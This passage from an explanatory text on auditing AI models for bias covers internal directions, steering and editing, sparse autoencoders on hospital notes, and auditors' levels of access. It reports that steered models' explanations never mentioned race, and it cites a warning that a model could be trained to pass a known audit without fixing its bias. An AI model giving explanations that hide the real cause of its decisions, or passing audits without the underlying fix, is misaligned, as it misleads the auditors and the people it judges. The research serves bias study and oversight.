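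Internal and external measurements sometimes agree. In a study of 29 models, Wang and colleagues found that alignment training shifted the internal representation of disability less favourably than those of race and gender, which matches the models' hiring decisions. But an internal difference alone is weak evidence of discrimination. If steering shows that the difference can change decisions, it is reasonable to call it a risk and test the outputs with a wider range of prompts.

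### Editing race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks used directions to reduce bias as well as to study it. Their edit has four steps, which they carry out separately for race and gender:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it usually varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
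3. Calculate each group's average score on u and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move the score of every token at every layer to b.

If v is a token's list of activations, the edited list is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where v · u is the token's score. In the two-number example, the midpoint between the experts' score of 4.6 and the beginners' −0.4 is 2.1. Leaving out the rescaling in step 2, the edit changes (4, 1) to (3.34, 0.12), which scores 2.1. Every other text would then have the same score.

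A simpler edit sets the score to zero. In the example, zero is close to the beginners' average, so the edit would make everyone look like a beginner. In practice, setting the scores to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In the four downloadable models, the full edit reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points in realistic prompts to typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who reduced the bias in their models by only about half and found that their method transferred poorly to new prompts.

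The side effects varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the share of candidates each model accepted in realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
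| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general, which an employer would notice. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain this model's rise of 13.5 points. Even if race and gender each made a difference of 11 points, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would add only about 11 points to the average.

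### What a successful edit leaves open

The edit leaves the résumé and the instructions unchanged, so if it closes the gap, the direction must have carried something that helped produce the gap. This is better evidence than finding information about race in the activations, for the same reason that a matched-pair test is better evidence than a correlation in hiring records.

It doesn't show that the direction represents race alone. Because names signal income too, a direction found by comparing them may combine the two.

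A successful edit also doesn't show that the information is gone. After Sharma removed the age direction from RETFound's activations on a larger set of eye photographs, simple classifiers that add up weighted activations could no longer predict whether patients were 60 or older. A small neural network still could, with a score of 0.715, down from 0.722 before the edit. A language model's later layers can also combine activations in complicated ways, so testers still have to check the model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks checked them, but only for IT jobs, two racial groups and two genders.

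Removing a direction can also destroy information the model needs. Glaucoma, an eye disease, becomes more common with age, and both ageing and glaucoma change the optic disc at the back of the eye. If removing the age direction makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have been using age as a shortcut, or the edit may have removed real signs of the disease.

Sharma separates these explanations by pairing each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither trait predicts the disease, then retraining the classifier and removing the directions again. If accuracy still falls, this suggests that the directions carried signs of the disease. Because removing any directions does some damage, Sharma also measures the average loss when the directions are based on randomly reassigned ages and sexes, and subtracts it.

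In all 12 combinations of model and diagnostic task, the remaining loss was below 0.005, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. This suggests that the models had been using age or sex as a shortcut. PAPILA was too small to match on sex as well as age, so its results are less certain. In four of the other combinations, matching on age alone left a small loss that disappeared after matching on sex too. An auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for real signs of disease.

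### Sparse autoencoders and patients' race

To find a direction this way, a tester must already have a concept in mind. To look for new concepts, the tester can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. The tester reads the texts that activate a feature and works out what they have in common.

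Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models reading hospital discharge notes. They looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the best predictor was a feature that responded to terms such as "African American". That feature alone scored 0.63 at predicting race in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance.

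The same feature responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A tester who compared only the models' answers might not have thought to look for these associations.

Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason.

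These increases don't measure how the models treat ordinary patients. The researchers chose how strongly to steer partly by how often the model then answered "yes", which favours large effects. Still, the contrast with the feature for white patients suggests that the models associate being Black with belligerence.

Switching the feature off reduced bias in a simple task, in which the models had to invent patients with particular conditions. The researchers compared this edit with an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

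| Condition | Black patients, no change | With the instruction | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The edit was much less useful when the models had to assess medical cases that were identical except for the patient's stated race. Race affected the models' preference for "yes" over "no" in all five tests, though not always to Black patients' disadvantage. In deciding whether to give pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one white patients. Switching off all the features the researchers had linked to race did not change the racial gap in three tests and reduced it slightly in two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four, but in the cocaine test it overcorrected.

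Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic cases, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical information. A tester would then have to decide whether each medical feature was standing in for race, which is the problem the tool was meant to solve. Ahsan and Wallace also don't want to remove race entirely, since it can be medically relevant.

Sharma found similar mixing in image models. Of the 20 features in RETFound that best predicted glaucoma, seven were also among the 20 that best predicted being 60 or older. Ready-made descriptions of features can mislead too. Ahsan and Wallace looked up a feature that was described as representing vehicle maintenance, but in hospital notes it often responded to heart valve replacements.

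Sparse autoencoders therefore look more useful for suggesting what to test than for removing bias. An auditor could use matched pairs of patient notes to test whether an unexpected association, such as the one between race and belligerence, affects decisions.

### What auditors can do with queries alone

Most outside auditors can't make any of these internal measurements. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies these categories to bias.

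| Access | What the auditor gets | Checks it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Matched pairs, selection rates on test cases |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each answer | Detecting shifts too small to change the answer |
| White-box | Activations and the ability to change or retrain the model | Directions, steering, editing, sparse autoencoders |
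| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, the developer's own test results | Data checks, tracing a bias to its source |

Black-box tests can prove that a bias exists by producing an example, but they can't prove that none exists, however many queries they use. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor tries, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test could train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. They argue that internal access can give stronger assurance. For example, if a classifier couldn't identify a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be evidence that the model doesn't flatter users according to their politics. Sharma's results show how such evidence could be misleading, because information that one kind of classifier misses may be available to another.

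*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that querying a system has the advantage of showing how it would behave in practice, and argues that every audit needs at least query access. The internal methods need it too, since Karvonen and Marks could tell that their edit had worked only by comparing the models' decisions.

An auditor can sometimes tell from scores alone that a model depends on a protected attribute. Sharma checked whether healthy patients' glaucoma scores rose with age, which should not happen if the model detects only the disease. On PAPILA, the correlation between age and RETFound's scores was 0.26. After further training on the same collection, it rose to between 0.47 and 0.50, although the model was no better at detecting glaucoma. An outside auditor with patients' ages and diagnoses could have found this change from the scores, but the removal test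 requires the model's activations.

Access has not improved much for outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), companies' internal teams may have full access, while competition is making companies more secretive about their data and models. The main exception is models that anyone can download, which include all the language models that researchers steered or edited in these experiments. Karvonen and Marks could not test their edit on the commercial models in their study because they did not have the models' files.

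Companies could allow deeper tests without giving away their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the model, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, from queries with minimal information to full internal access with comprehensive information. The levels are meant to clarify an EU code of practice that calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, but an auditor looking for bias would need the same kinds of access.

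Auditors need time as well as access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an auditor might manage a matched-pair test for one job, but would struggle to find directions, compare them with random ones and test their effect on decisions across many jobs.
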